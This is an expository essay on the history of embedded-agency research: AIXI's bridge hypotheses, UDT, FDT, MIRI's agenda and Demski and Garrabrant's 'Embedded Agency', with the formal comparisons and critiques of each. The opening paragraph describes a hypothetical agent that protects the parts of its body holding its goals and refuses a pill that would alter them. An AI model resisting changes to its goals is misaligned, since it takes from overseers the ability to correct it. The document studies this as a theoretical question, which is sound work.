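AIXI has a single bridge rule, that it perceives whatever symbol the environment program prints. A naturalized agent would consider many bridge hypotheses and learn which are true. In *Bridge Collapse*, Cai wants as many grey tiles as possible and learns that its perception depends on a tile on its left side. It infers that if this tile broke, its actions would no longer fit the world and there would be fewer grey tiles, so it protects the tile. The programmer doesn't have to foresee that danger. Cai can reason the same way about the parts of its body that hold its goals, and refuse a pill that would alter them.

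The linking has to be selective. Bensinger describes TALE-SPIN, a 1976 story-writing program that treated gravity as a character that moves others. When an ant fell into a river, the program concluded that gravity was in the river too and drowned because it had no friends to rescue it. TALE-SPIN put too few barriers between kinds of things, whereas AIXI completely separates its thoughts from everything else.

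Bensinger offered no algorithm and called his posts a first statement of the problem. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, another post in the series, concedes that bridge hypotheses are "extremely awkward". A prior has to weigh physical hypotheses against bridge hypotheses, and if it penalizes complexity more heavily in one than the other, the agent will learn the wrong things. A bridge that works for one kind of brain may also fail after an upgrade. A more direct repair would be to have Solomonoff's distribution predict the agent's actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter noted in 2025 that researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

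Bensinger described naturalized induction as the problem of defining priors that give an AI a reasonable initial view of its own place in the world. His remedy would change AIXI's hypotheses and their weights, but he said much less about how to compare actions. Even a perfect set of bridge hypotheses would not settle that question. If Cai's model of the world includes the process that produces its next action, Cai still has to work out what would happen if that process produced a different action. TDT and UDT were attempts to solve this problem.

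### Dai's case that the problem was already solved

In March 2014 Bensinger posted *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, which describes the three symptoms. In the comments, Dai asked whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time writing up a problem that already had a solution.

Dai's argument starts from the fact that mathematical truths constrain physical objects. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it, whatever the computer's design or material. The output of a decision algorithm is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences for physical objects too. An agent can therefore choose its output based on those consequences, as UDT does.

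In practice an agent will be unsure which physical systems run its algorithm. Dai compared this to being unsure whether some computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem. Any intelligent system that uses mathematics to predict physical things must handle such uncertainty. If it can handle it in general, it can handle it for its own algorithm, without special hypotheses about agents and their experiences.

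Another commenter explained how a UDT agent would avoid the symptoms Bensinger described. The agent looks through its models of the universe for everything that depends on its output. If one output leads to an anvil landing on its computer, much less of the modeled world will depend on the agent afterwards, and it will rank that outcome low unless its preferences are very strange. If another output leads to a faster copy of the agent, more of the world will depend on its choices, so it has a reason to improve itself. It also has no reward channel to seize, because its preferences are about the universe.

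The anvil case shows how UDT differs from AIXI. After the anvil lands, Dai's world-program stops calling the agent's algorithm, S, but keeps running. If the agent wants grey tiles, it can count the tiles in the rest of that history and compare them with the tiles in a history where it survives, without needing a hypothesis about what death will be like.

The argument still assumes that the agent has good models of the universe and gives them sensible weights. An agent that had never encountered heavy objects could make the same mistake as AIXI. But a UDT agent can learn from what happens to other machines, because the same physics governs them and the computer running S. The commenter also admitted that the hard part would be building a physical computer whose behaviour reliably follows the mathematical description.

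The five-and-ten problem raises a further difficulty. A UDT agent that relied on an unsafe proof search could find a spurious proof that leaving the anvil alone leads to disaster, and so drop the anvil. The commenter's argument works only if the agent can tell what would really follow from outputs it doesn't give.

### What Yudkowsky accepted and rejected

Yudkowsky thought it plausible, and exciting, that UDT answered part of the question of how to write bridging laws, but he would not call it a full solution. The version of UDT he wrote as an equation chooses the best map from sequences of sensory input to actions, so someone has to specify in advance what counts as sensory input.

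His second objection concerned Dai's mathematical intuition. Suppose two descriptions of the same world differ only in how they encode a camera's image, with one writing light as 1 and dark as 0 and the other doing the reverse. An agent that settles on a policy for the first encoding has also settled on the matching policy for the second. With a good mathematical intuition, the agent would recognize this without a separate rule from the designer connecting the two. Yudkowsky agreed that this ought to work in principle, but nobody had a mathematical intuition that could do it. He acknowledged that every decision theory in this family, including his own, had the same gap.

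He then listed questions that UDT leaves open:

- Which universes should the agent consider, and with what weights?
- How does it find the processes in a universe that perform the same computation as itself?
- How can it reason about a world much larger than its own memory, in which it can't simulate every atom?
- How should it modify itself, given that it is made of parts?

Dai agreed that the first question was unsolved. He thought answers to the others might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky doubted this and compared it to hoping that the right prior would follow from the rules of probability. He expected such a theory to supply the basic rules but leave most of the work still to do.

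Logical induction, which came two years later, gives Yudkowsky's position some support. It supplies the kind of probabilities Dai's approach needs, but no procedure for finding copies of an agent in a physical world.

### Adding a sensor

Dai did not see why a fixed definition of sensory input was a problem. A preprocessor could turn the sensor data into a digital format and pass it to UDT, which would send its chosen output to the motors. He asked why an agent would ever need to do without such a boundary.

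Yudkowsky answered with the example of a new sensor. Suppose the agent controls a door and has a light sensor with two readings. A policy specifies whether to open or close the door for each reading, so there are four policies. Someone then adds a thermometer, also with two readings. There are now four possible inputs and 16 policies, and the agent's old policy has no entry for "dark and hot".

A preprocessor can handle this if its designer plans ahead. It could encode any sensor data as a string of bits, and UDT could choose a policy for all strings up to some length. The policy would then have an entry for "dark and hot" before anyone bought the thermometer. To fill in that entry, the agent would look for possible worlds in which S receives that string, including worlds in which someone has installed a thermometer. The connection between the string and the temperature is a fact about those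 worlds, so the agent doesn't need a separate bridge rule for it.

The preprocessor is less help if the agent discovers that a stray pattern in its own memory tracks the temperature, because S never receives that information. Yudkowsky thought it more natural for an AI to adopt a bridge hypothesis that treats any event in its memory as an observation, and to update on it. A UDT agent could instead build a successor with a different preprocessor, judging that action by its consequences like any other, but it would have to trust the successor's reasoning. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, because an agent that tries to prove that its successor's conclusions are true can't, in general, prove that its own axioms are reliable. Yudkowsky said the approaches might fit together if building successors caused no new problems for UDT, but he called that a big assumption.

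In a separate LessWrong discussion, a participant objected that UDT puts the agent in a "Cartesian bubble", with the rest of the universe outside. Another participant replied with the example of a Game of Life grid that starts from a simple pattern and, after a very long time, evolves a structure equivalent to the agent's source code. UDT applies to that structure, although nobody gave the agent a place in the grid or a channel into it. This is a good answer to the objection that UDT puts a boundary in the physical world. But the sensor example shows that UDT's equation still has a boundary between the input and the rest of the agent's state, which matters when the agent wants to redesign itself.

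### Kosoy's updateless intelligence metric

Yudkowsky had asked whether any version of UDT maximized over something other than maps from sensory input to actions. Vanessa Kosoy, who then posted as Squark, replied that her updateless intelligence metric did. It considers an abstract robot, made up of a universal Turing machine with input channels, and looks for the best program the robot could run. A program's score can therefore depend on how many steps it takes and what its memory contains, which a map from inputs to actions doesn't specify. Kosoy said that input channels and other events in memory have a similar status in her formalism, which is directly relevant to the stray pattern that tracks the temperature.

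Her prior also differs from AIXI's because it applies Solomonoff's weights to bit sequences that represent the universe rather than to sequences of sensory data. The agent's observations are then part of what happens in a universe, and the hypotheses don't have to be programs whose purpose is to send the agent data.

Kosoy's proposal combined the two lines of work. She had offered an earlier version under *Bridge Collapse* in February to fix AIXI's dualism, and said she had since found the correct way to use UDT in it. Like Orseau and Ring's definition, hers scores whole programs from the outside. Her metric ranks programs, but she could not write down the best program of a given length. She took her treatment of logical uncertainty from notes on a MIRI workshop, and said it still ran into the obstacle from Löb's theorem. She expected to publish a solution soon. She later returned to naturalized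 induction with a different theory, which AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses.

### What would count as a solution

Part of the dispute was about the word "solved". Dai held that a problem is solved if it has been correctly reduced to another that researchers must solve anyway. Yudkowsky replied that Dai had perhaps reduced one small part of a large problem to another problem, which UDT had not solved. Bensinger proposed a more useful test, under which merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or the merger teaches us something important about the original.

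Dai's reduction passes part of this test. It shows that an agent can represent its own destruction without a special theory of experience, and it explains why preferences about the world suit an agent that is part of it. It does not make the remaining problem easier, because the solution now depends on logical counterfactuals, which were poorly understood in 2014. Bensinger asked for concrete cases in which a UDT agent does better than AIXI, since these would show that AIXI's failure has a formal solution. The anvil argument was a candidate, but it was informal and not a proof.

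The exchange also shows how little the two lines of work had merged by then, even among people who knew one another. Dai had attended two MIRI workshops on decision theory and recalled nobody there who expected UDT to have trouble with this kind of problem. He found AIXI's defects so obvious that he doubted the value of explaining them at length. Bensinger replied that he and several others didn't understand UDT well enough to judge, and that it might take another workshop to settle whether UDT solved the problem or only restated it. Yudkowsky's objections raised many of the problems that Demski and Garrabrant later divided into decision theory, world-models that fit inside the world, and trusting a successor.

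## 2014 to 2017: A shared research agenda and the first formal comparisons

MIRI put both problems into one research program in 2014. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described six topics for research on AI systems that would be smarter than people and still pursue the goals they were given. Two of these topics are realistic world-models and decision theory, each with its own list of open problems.

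### Two entries in MIRI's agenda

The goal of both entries is a definition of ideal behavior, not a program that anyone could run. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to the history of computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without that idea it would be hard to explain why a practical chess program works.

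The entry on world-models begins with Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff's learner considers every computable world, but a learner that is part of the world should consider only worlds that contain it. Nobody knew how to define the set of worlds that contain a given algorithm, or what a preference for simplicity would mean within that set. This is Bensinger's problem of naturalized induction.

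The entry also describes a difficulty about goals. Suppose we want a system to produce diamond, which we define as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system's best model of the world uses quantum physics, the system has to identify diamond in that model before it can tell whether the amount has increased.

The entry on decision theory is about what would happen if a deterministic program did something it will not in fact do. Its main example is a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. AIXI does not come up in this entry, and predictors and copies do not come up in the entry on world-models.

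A third topic, logical uncertainty, connects the two. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of it was probably necessary for both naturalized induction and a satisfactory account of counterfactuals. This shared need does not make them the same problem, and the agenda presented them together without trying to derive either from the other.

### A deterministic program in a deterministic world

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein start from an agent that is part of its world. They imagine a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment, so there is exactly one action it will take. To judge whether this action is the best one, a theorist needs a list of the actions the procedure could have taken and a description of the world that would have resulted from each.

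They leave aside how to list the available actions, though they give an example of how hard this can be. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an evolutionary algorithm that they had set to design an oscillating circuit. It used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Someone listing the available actions beforehand would probably not have included that.

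Even with a list of actions, neither standard theory can describe the alternative worlds. EDT has Emmy's difficulty because all but one of the actions have probability zero in a sufficiently accurate description. CDT needs a causal graph in which the action is a single node, but an accurate description of a computer contains transistors, none of which corresponds to the action.

A theorist could draw a boundary around some of the transistors and treat whatever happens inside it as one event. This may be good enough in practice, but it discards information. Suppose the agent can overheat, and some choices take more calculation than others. A graph that shows only the final choice may leave out the heat produced in making it. Orseau and Ring had made a similar point about AIXI, whose calculations affect the world only through its outputs. Applying the critique of AIXI to the standard theory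 of rational choice connects the two more closely than the agenda did.

Soares and Fallenstein also give new cases in which each theory loses money. In the one for EDT, an agent that trades on the stock market believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. The message explains all this.

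An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, so it pays. Because it would pay, it gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and it loses about $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, all from the scandal. CDT refuses, since paying can't affect whether there was a scandal.

CDT does badly against a different blackmailer. This one can release a computer virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he releases it only if he is confident the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, so he releases it.

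A capable CDT agent may not fix this weakness even if it can rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein suppose that the blackmailer has a copy of the agent's original code, and that the agent has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides. A CDT agent leaves its code unchanged because it treats the copy as a separate program whose decision it can't affect. If that program leads the blackmailer to expect payment, the agent sees no point in committing itself to refuse. This example turns Yudkowsky's observation about agents that rewrite themselves at 7 a.m. into an argument that designers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the machine.

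The case also separates two ideas that UDT combines. A version of CDT that chooses a whole policy in advance will refuse the ordinary blackmailer but still pay the one who holds its original code. To refuse both, an agent must also treat the copy's decision as its own. Soares and Fallenstein stated this requirement but could not formalize it, for the same reasons that the earlier attempts with graphs and proofs had failed.

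### Conditioning and intervening over many steps

Hutter took part in the first formal comparison, a 2015 paper by Everitt and colleagues. They began it at a MIRI-sponsored workshop in Canberra, and Soares commented on the paper, so the two groups were working together by then.

AIXI's formula fits what they call a dualistic model, in which the theorist supplies a probability distribution over percepts for each action. In their physicalistic model, a hidden state s contains information about the agent that the agent can't see, and the agent's model of the world, μ, includes beliefs about what the agent itself will do. If h is the history of actions and percepts so far, the model splits up as follows:

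$$\mu(s, h) = \mu(s)\prod_{i}\mu(a_i \mid s, h_{<i})\;\mu(e_i \mid s, h_{<i}, a_i)$$

AIXI's weights correspond to the first factor, and its environment programs correspond to the last. Nothing in AIXI corresponds to the middle factor, which gives the probability of the agent's own action. Including that factor makes past actions evidence about the hidden state, even for an agent that follows CDT. For example, someone who remembers petting every kitten she has met can infer that she may have the parasite.

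The model must give every action some probability, because the agent can't condition on an action with zero probability. Everitt and colleagues point out that this makes the model wrong, since the agent's actual policy is deterministic. They accept the mismatch because they are studying errors in planning, not modeling.

They then extend EDT and CDT to an agent that acts repeatedly over a fixed lifetime of m steps. EDT can be extended in two ways. Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) conditions on the next action only, while sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) also conditions on the rest of the policy π. Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) intervenes on the next action. Each theory values an action by adding the utility u of the next percept to the value of what follows:

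$$\text{SAEDT:}\quad V(h\,a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t \mid h, a_t)\,\big[u(e_t)+V(h\,a_t e_t)\big]$$

$$\text{SPEDT:}\quad V(h\,a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t \mid h, a_t, \pi_{t+1:m})\,\big[u(e_t)+V(h\,a_t e_t)\big]$$

$$\text{SCDT:}\quad V(h\,a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t \mid h, do(a_t))\,\big[u(e_t)+V(h\,a_t e_t)\big]$$

All three extensions consider only plans that the agent would still want to follow when the time came. CDT has just one extension because intervening on an action provides no evidence about anything earlier. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probability for the next percept as intervening on the next action.

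Their example of a disagreement adds a doctor to the problem of the parasite and the kitten. Half of all agents have the parasite. The doctor will remove it before it does any harm, for a fee of 4 units of utility. An infected agent who stays away from the doctor becomes sick and loses 10 units. An agent who stays away is certain to meet a kitten if she is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if she is infected. Petting it is worth 1 unit. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2.

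An evidential agent won't pet any kitten, because petting it would be bad news. So she has to compare seeing the doctor, worth −4, with not seeing the doctor and not petting a kitten.

- **SAEDT** sees the doctor. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to stay away, so staying away is no evidence of anything. The agent has a probability of 0.4 of becoming sick without meeting a kitten, and a probability of 0.6 of meeting one. If she meets one and leaves it alone, the chance that she is infected is 1 in 21. Staying away is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3.
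- **SPEDT** stays away. The agent counts her future restraint as evidence from the start, and this lowers the probability of becoming sick without meeting a kitten from 0.4 to 10/31. Staying away is then worth about −3.5.
- **SCDT** sees the doctor. A causal agent would pet the kitten if she met one, and staying away with that plan is worth −4.4.

The SPEDT agent skips a treatment that is worth its price because of how she would behave towards a kitten she may never meet. Her choice also depends on how the model handles an agent who becomes sick without meeting a kitten. Such an agent still has a second, meaningless action to take, and the model gives the action her policy prescribes a probability of one half, which halves the weight of those histories. If that probability were one, the same formula would value staying away from the doctor at about −5.1, and she would go.

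SPEDT has this weakness because it conditions on the actions that occur within a history, and a history without a kitten doesn't show what the agent would have done with one. A policy in UDT also covers inputs that never arrive, but in UDT the policy for those inputs matters because something else in the world, such as a predictor, responds to it.

Another of their problems lets the agent look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents prefer not to look. SPEDT assigns $990,000 to taking one box without looking, and the same amount to looking and then taking one box whatever is inside. But it excludes the second plan, because an agent who has seen the contents will want both boxes. UDT would allow that plan, since a UDT agent carries out the plan that was best in advance.

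SCDT's choices can depend on whether a modeler represents uncertainty as a hidden state or as chance in what happens to the agent. The modeler can switch from the first to the second without changing the probability of any action or percept given the history. This switch doesn't affect the choices of SAEDT or SPEDT, but it makes SCDT agree with SAEDT, because there is no longer a hidden state whose probability the intervention could hold fixed. The modeler therefore has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues had no general principle for that.

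They judge a theory by how much utility its agents get. They endorse none of the three theories by that standard, because SCDT fails in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories fail in the parasite problems. They also concede that none of these agents is fully physicalistic. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, the graph leaves out the logical connection between the copies because it is not causal. They call TDT and UDT more physicalistic but not yet formalized.

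The paper brought the dispute between conditioning and intervening into the mathematics of universal AI. It covers choice but not learning, because the agent receives μ at the start and does not have to learn a model of a world that contains the agent itself.

### The intervention moves to the function

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the Newcomb line for philosophers in 2017 as functional decision theory (FDT). They describe all three theories in the same way. An agent has a model of the world, modifies it to represent taking each action, and picks the action whose modified model looks best. The theories differ in how they modify the model. Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is everything she has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome:

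$$\text{CDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_a\; E\big[V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\big]$$

$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_a\; E\big[V \mid do(\text{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big]$$

FDT applies Pearl's operation to the output of the function the agent is computing, as TDT did with its node D, whereas CDT applies it to her physical act. The underlined letters mark the name of a variable in her model. She can reason about this variable without knowing its value, and a standard theorem about programs that contain their own descriptions ensures that the self-reference is harmless.

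Anything that depends on the function's output changes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, and count ordinary causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. In Yudkowsky's earlier example, two distant calculators doing the same sum depend subjunctively on the function they both compute. If both are pink, their colors don't depend on each other, because painting one green would leave the other pink.

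The formulas also treat observations differently. CDT conditions on what the agent has seen, whereas FDT uses the observation only to determine which variable to set, which is the function's output on that input. The difference matters in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees two full boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, and CDT and EDT recommend doing so. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because if the function returned "take both" on that input, the second box would probably have been empty.

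In this respect FDT is closer to UDT than to TDT, which still conditions on facts that do not depend on the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but they write the paper in terms of single actions because the problems it discusses do not require choosing policies.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical statement and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They could not define one, so FDT has to be given the graph G. Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their argument for FDT relies on problems involving predictors and twins, and the formula takes the agent's model of the world as given. FDT therefore made the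 Newcomb line of research more precise but brought it no closer to a theory of how an embedded agent learns.

### Schwarz's objections

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), presents the objections he had made as a referee for a journal that rejected the FDT paper. Some of these concern what FDT recommends. Suppose an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face such a situation again. FDT tells her to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is not one of her options. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

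Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that FDT agents end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among agents who see two full boxes, CDT agents leave with $1,001,000 and FDT agents with $1,000,000. CDT agents also do better among agents who are already being blackmailed, because they pay.

The best reply came from a commenter called artifax, who pointed out that FDT agents are seldom in the situations where they do worse. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, 99% of FDT agents see two full boxes, compared with 1% of CDT agents. An FDT agent who takes both boxes when the second is empty averages $990,010, while a CDT agent averages $11,000.

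Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He still preferred to compare the theories within each decision problem, regardless of how the agent came to face it, though he said he could not prove that this test was better. The disagreement is therefore about whether to judge rationality from before the prediction or from the moment of choice. An AI designer has a reason to judge it from before the prediction, since the design is part of what the predictor sees. But Schwarz pointed out that a designer could also get twins to cooperate by building CDT agents that care about each other.

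Schwarz also describes a case where he thinks FDT does worse on any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Artifax objected that the father's father must then have reasoned the same way, and so on back to a first ancestor who had no such reason, so the case is contradictory. The objection works only if every generation is certain to follow FDT and face the same choice. Schwarz supposed only that the man's father probably did, so his example survives.

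Other objections concern the theory's foundations. Under FDT, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it doesn't have. If she stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false, her probabilities no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility from simpler principles of preference, also covers FDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. He also asks whether supposing a different answer to one problem changes FDT's answers to others. If it does, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

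Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a given act, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They objected that she would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function making a different prediction, which brings back the impossible supposition. This objection is less convincing if the predictor studied the agent herself, since it would then have studied a different person. It is more convincing for a twin who was built independently, because the twin would have stayed the same if the agent had been another kind of person, and the reason to cooperate would disappear.

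These technical objections are the more serious ones, because Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no account of such suppositions. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and note that people manage to reason about how others will predict them, which gives some reason to think an account is possible.

### Finding one's own actions in a physical world

In every graph in these papers, someone has labeled a node as the agent's act or decision. In 2017 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld argued that EDT and CDT need a solution to naturalized induction to work without such a label, because an agent in a physical world first has to identify its own actions.

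Suppose an agent's world model describes only atoms and their movements. To condition or intervene on opening a valve, the agent needs to know which movements count as its opening the valve. The model doesn't label those movements, so the agent needs what Bensinger called a bridge hypothesis.

The choice of bridge can change the decision. Two waterworks might run similar but not identical programs, where opening the valve fills a reservoir at one and floods a town at the other. If both programs count as the agent, "I open the valve" includes the flood under both CDT and EDT. If only the first program counts, the second valve does not affect the decision under CDT, and the flood matters under EDT only as far as the two programs' choices are correlated.

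This argument connects the two lines of research more closely than MIRI's agenda did. In the agenda, both problems needed a theory of logical uncertainty. Oesterheld argues that in a physical world, no one can apply the rules philosophers developed for Newcomb's problem without first solving the problem that critics of AIXI raised.

Dai answered arguments of this kind as he had answered Bensinger in 2014, by saying that a UDT agent chooses the output of its algorithm, S, and does not have to pick out any physical event as its own action. At the waterworks, the agent would try to work out whether the second program's output depends on the output of S, and would not also have to decide whether the second program is "itself".

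This removes the need for a bridge between the agent's actions and the atoms, but only if the agent can tell which physical processes depend on S. Yudkowsky and Soares described this open problem when they asked how an agent could learn the graph G. Yudkowsky's 2014 objection about inputs also still applied, because someone has to specify what counts as an input to S.

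## 2018: "Embedded Agency" states the two problems as one

In "Embedded Agency", posted in 2018 and partly hand-drawn, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant trace both the puzzles about predictors and the complaints about AIXI to the fact that the agent is inside the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Demski and Garrabrant regard AIXI as a good theory of agents like Alexei and want an equally clear theory of agents like Emmy.

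### The 2018 text and the 2020 revision

Much of the best-known wording is later than 2018. Demski and Garrabrant followed the posts with a lightly rewritten paper in early 2019, and substantially changed every version in August 2020. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* lists the changes, and MIRI's *September 2020 newsletter* (2020) names exploration and Newcomblike problems among the new discussions. Comparing that list with the early paper gives this division:

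| Part of the argument | By early 2019 | New in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing requires a function from actions to outcomes | Present | |
| Conditioning gives 0/0 | Present | Why a Bayesian agent would know its own action |
| Random exploration | Two short objections | A full discussion, with a security guard as the example |
| Newcomblike problems | A paragraph on copies | A full section, with the image of several agent-shaped pieces |
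| The high/low card game | Present | The term "observation counterfactual" |
| UDT needs an earlier self that foresees everything | Present | A remark that UDT also does well in Newcomblike problems |

The early text already treated the two problems as one and connected UDT to world-models. The fullest explanation of how Newcomb's problem fits in came almost two years later.

### The argument in steps

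The part of the argument that concerns decisions has eight premises:

1. An agent that picks the best action needs a function f that gives a score for each available action a. It then computes argmax f(a), the action with the highest score.
2. AIXI gets this function from its framework. Each environment is a program that accepts any action through a fixed channel, so every action has an outcome.
3. An embedded agent's world contains the agent. Her action is one more fact about that world, which has no input where a different action could go.
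4. She therefore has to construct f from what she knows about the world.
5. If she conditions on an action that she knows she won't take, she gets 0/0.
6. If she intervenes on her action, she needs a division between herself and the rest of the world, and only an outside observer has drawn one.
7. A world larger than the agent can contain copies and predictors of her, so a single cut around her body misses other places where her decision matters.
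8. UDT handles many such cases by choosing a policy in advance, but this requires a list of every possibility, and an agent smaller than her world may be unable to make one.

The sixth premise is partly a reconstruction, because Demski and Garrabrant don't discuss Pearl's operator or cite his work. Their point is about anyone who describes a decision problem from outside. Garrabrant applied it to causal interventions in a reply to a reader.

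### Conditioning on an action that will not happen

Suppose Emmy can take $5 or $10 and is certain that she will take the $5. Let A be the statement that she takes the $10, and B the statement that she ends up with $10. Since A has probability zero, so does "A and B":

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The early text suggested that an agent might learn her action while planning ahead or working through a game. The 2020 text gives a stronger reason to think she could know it. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and what a program returns on a given input is a logical truth. A Bayesian agent who knows her source code should therefore know her action. An agent with limited computing time may stay unsure, but this isn't guaranteed.

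Many people reply that no machine can be certain of its hardware, so every action keeps some small probability. Demski and Garrabrant answer that this uncertainty often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about what happens within that 95%.

Giving an action a small probability also lets the agent calculate its expected value, but the result may still not make sense. "Embedded Agency" describes an agent who almost always takes the left path. She would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits, in which case she would be insane and much else would go wrong. She therefore expects going right to turn out terribly, so she goes left. Soares and Fallenstein's agent made the same mistake with its two bills.

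A reader named Abe Dillon objected that a camera isn't insane because a cosmic ray has turned one of its pixels white. Most faults are similarly minor, but the example only requires the agent to believe that this fault is serious. When she conditions on going right, she relies on her beliefs about the rare cases in which she does so, and she goes right too rarely to learn what would happen to a healthy agent there.

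### The hole that an outside observer leaves

From outside, anyone can see that taking the $10 is better. Demski and Garrabrant say this is because the writer of a decision problem describes the situation first and then supplies an agent. If one agent does badly, the writer can try another. To swap agents, the writer must already have divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and Demski and Garrabrant call this division most of the work. Emmy can't observe how the world would respond to a different agent in her place.

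An intervention requires the same hole, because someone must first have decided which part of the world is the action.

A reader called Gurkenglas tried to do without one in a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), which contains this part of the argument. His agent gives every action at least an infinitesimal probability ε, smaller than any ordinary positive number. It looks for a proof that its utility depends on its action probabilities in a particular linear way, and then chooses the best probabilities. Suppose it found a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing. It would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε, but would actually get 5 + 5ε. Acting on the proof would make its conclusion false, so Löb's theorem no longer produces the proof.

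Garrabrant replied that this works by giving the agent private random bits and promising that they affect nothing else. Conditioning on those bits is like changing the agent's action from outside, so the proposal includes a causal intervention without stating it. He thought a true source of randomness would let an agent carry out CDT.

To expose the hidden boundary, Garrabrant moved the difficulty outside the agent. Two identical agents each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that an agent takes the $10. If the agent proves that its twin always does the same as itself, it calculates its utility as 5 + 5p. If it proves by Löb's theorem that the twin takes $5, it calculates 5 − 5p. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting formulas falls back on taking $5. Both agents would then take $5, so a proof that the twin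 takes $5 would make that conclusion true, which is the premise Löb's theorem needs.

Gurkenglas answered that neither agent can prove the two will match, because each has its own infinitesimal chance of deviating, and the exchange ended there. His answer works if the twins' random bits are independent, but then the designer has again specified where each agent's private randomness ends and the world begins.

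Dillon thought the worry was misplaced, since a processor has a definite number of pins and a person a definite number of motor neurons. Another commenter, dxu, replied that physical things don't come labeled "input" or "output", and that a computer also affects its surroundings through its waste heat. Dillon is right that an engineer can usually list a machine's intended outputs. But a predictor who has read the machine's code responds to its decision without using the pins. The list also doesn't settle what else would be different if the same program had put a different voltage on a pin.

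Demski agreed in a later comment that an agent who can draw a boundary between herself and her environment has no five-and-ten problem. He wanted a decision theory for agents who use all their knowledge without treating facts about themselves separately.

People seem to manage this. When a reader pointed out in 2018 that any human would take the $10, Demski answered that a person who knows she will take it may also have absurd ideas about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. Her idea does no harm because it concerns the worse option, whereas a formal agent can have an equally absurd idea about the better option and never correct it. This answer became part of the text in 2020, along with an admission that human decision-making does something here that nobody yet understands.

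### Why random exploration does not repair the function

An agent could also learn what its actions do by trying them. In ε-exploration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the agent usually does what it thinks best but takes another action at random with a small probability ε. If it plays similar games often enough, it collects real data on every action.

The revised text on MIRI's blog adds the condition that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory turns as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. A good way to meet the condition is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. This resembles Nesov's rule of playing chicken with the universe, except that the agent relies on experience instead of proofs.

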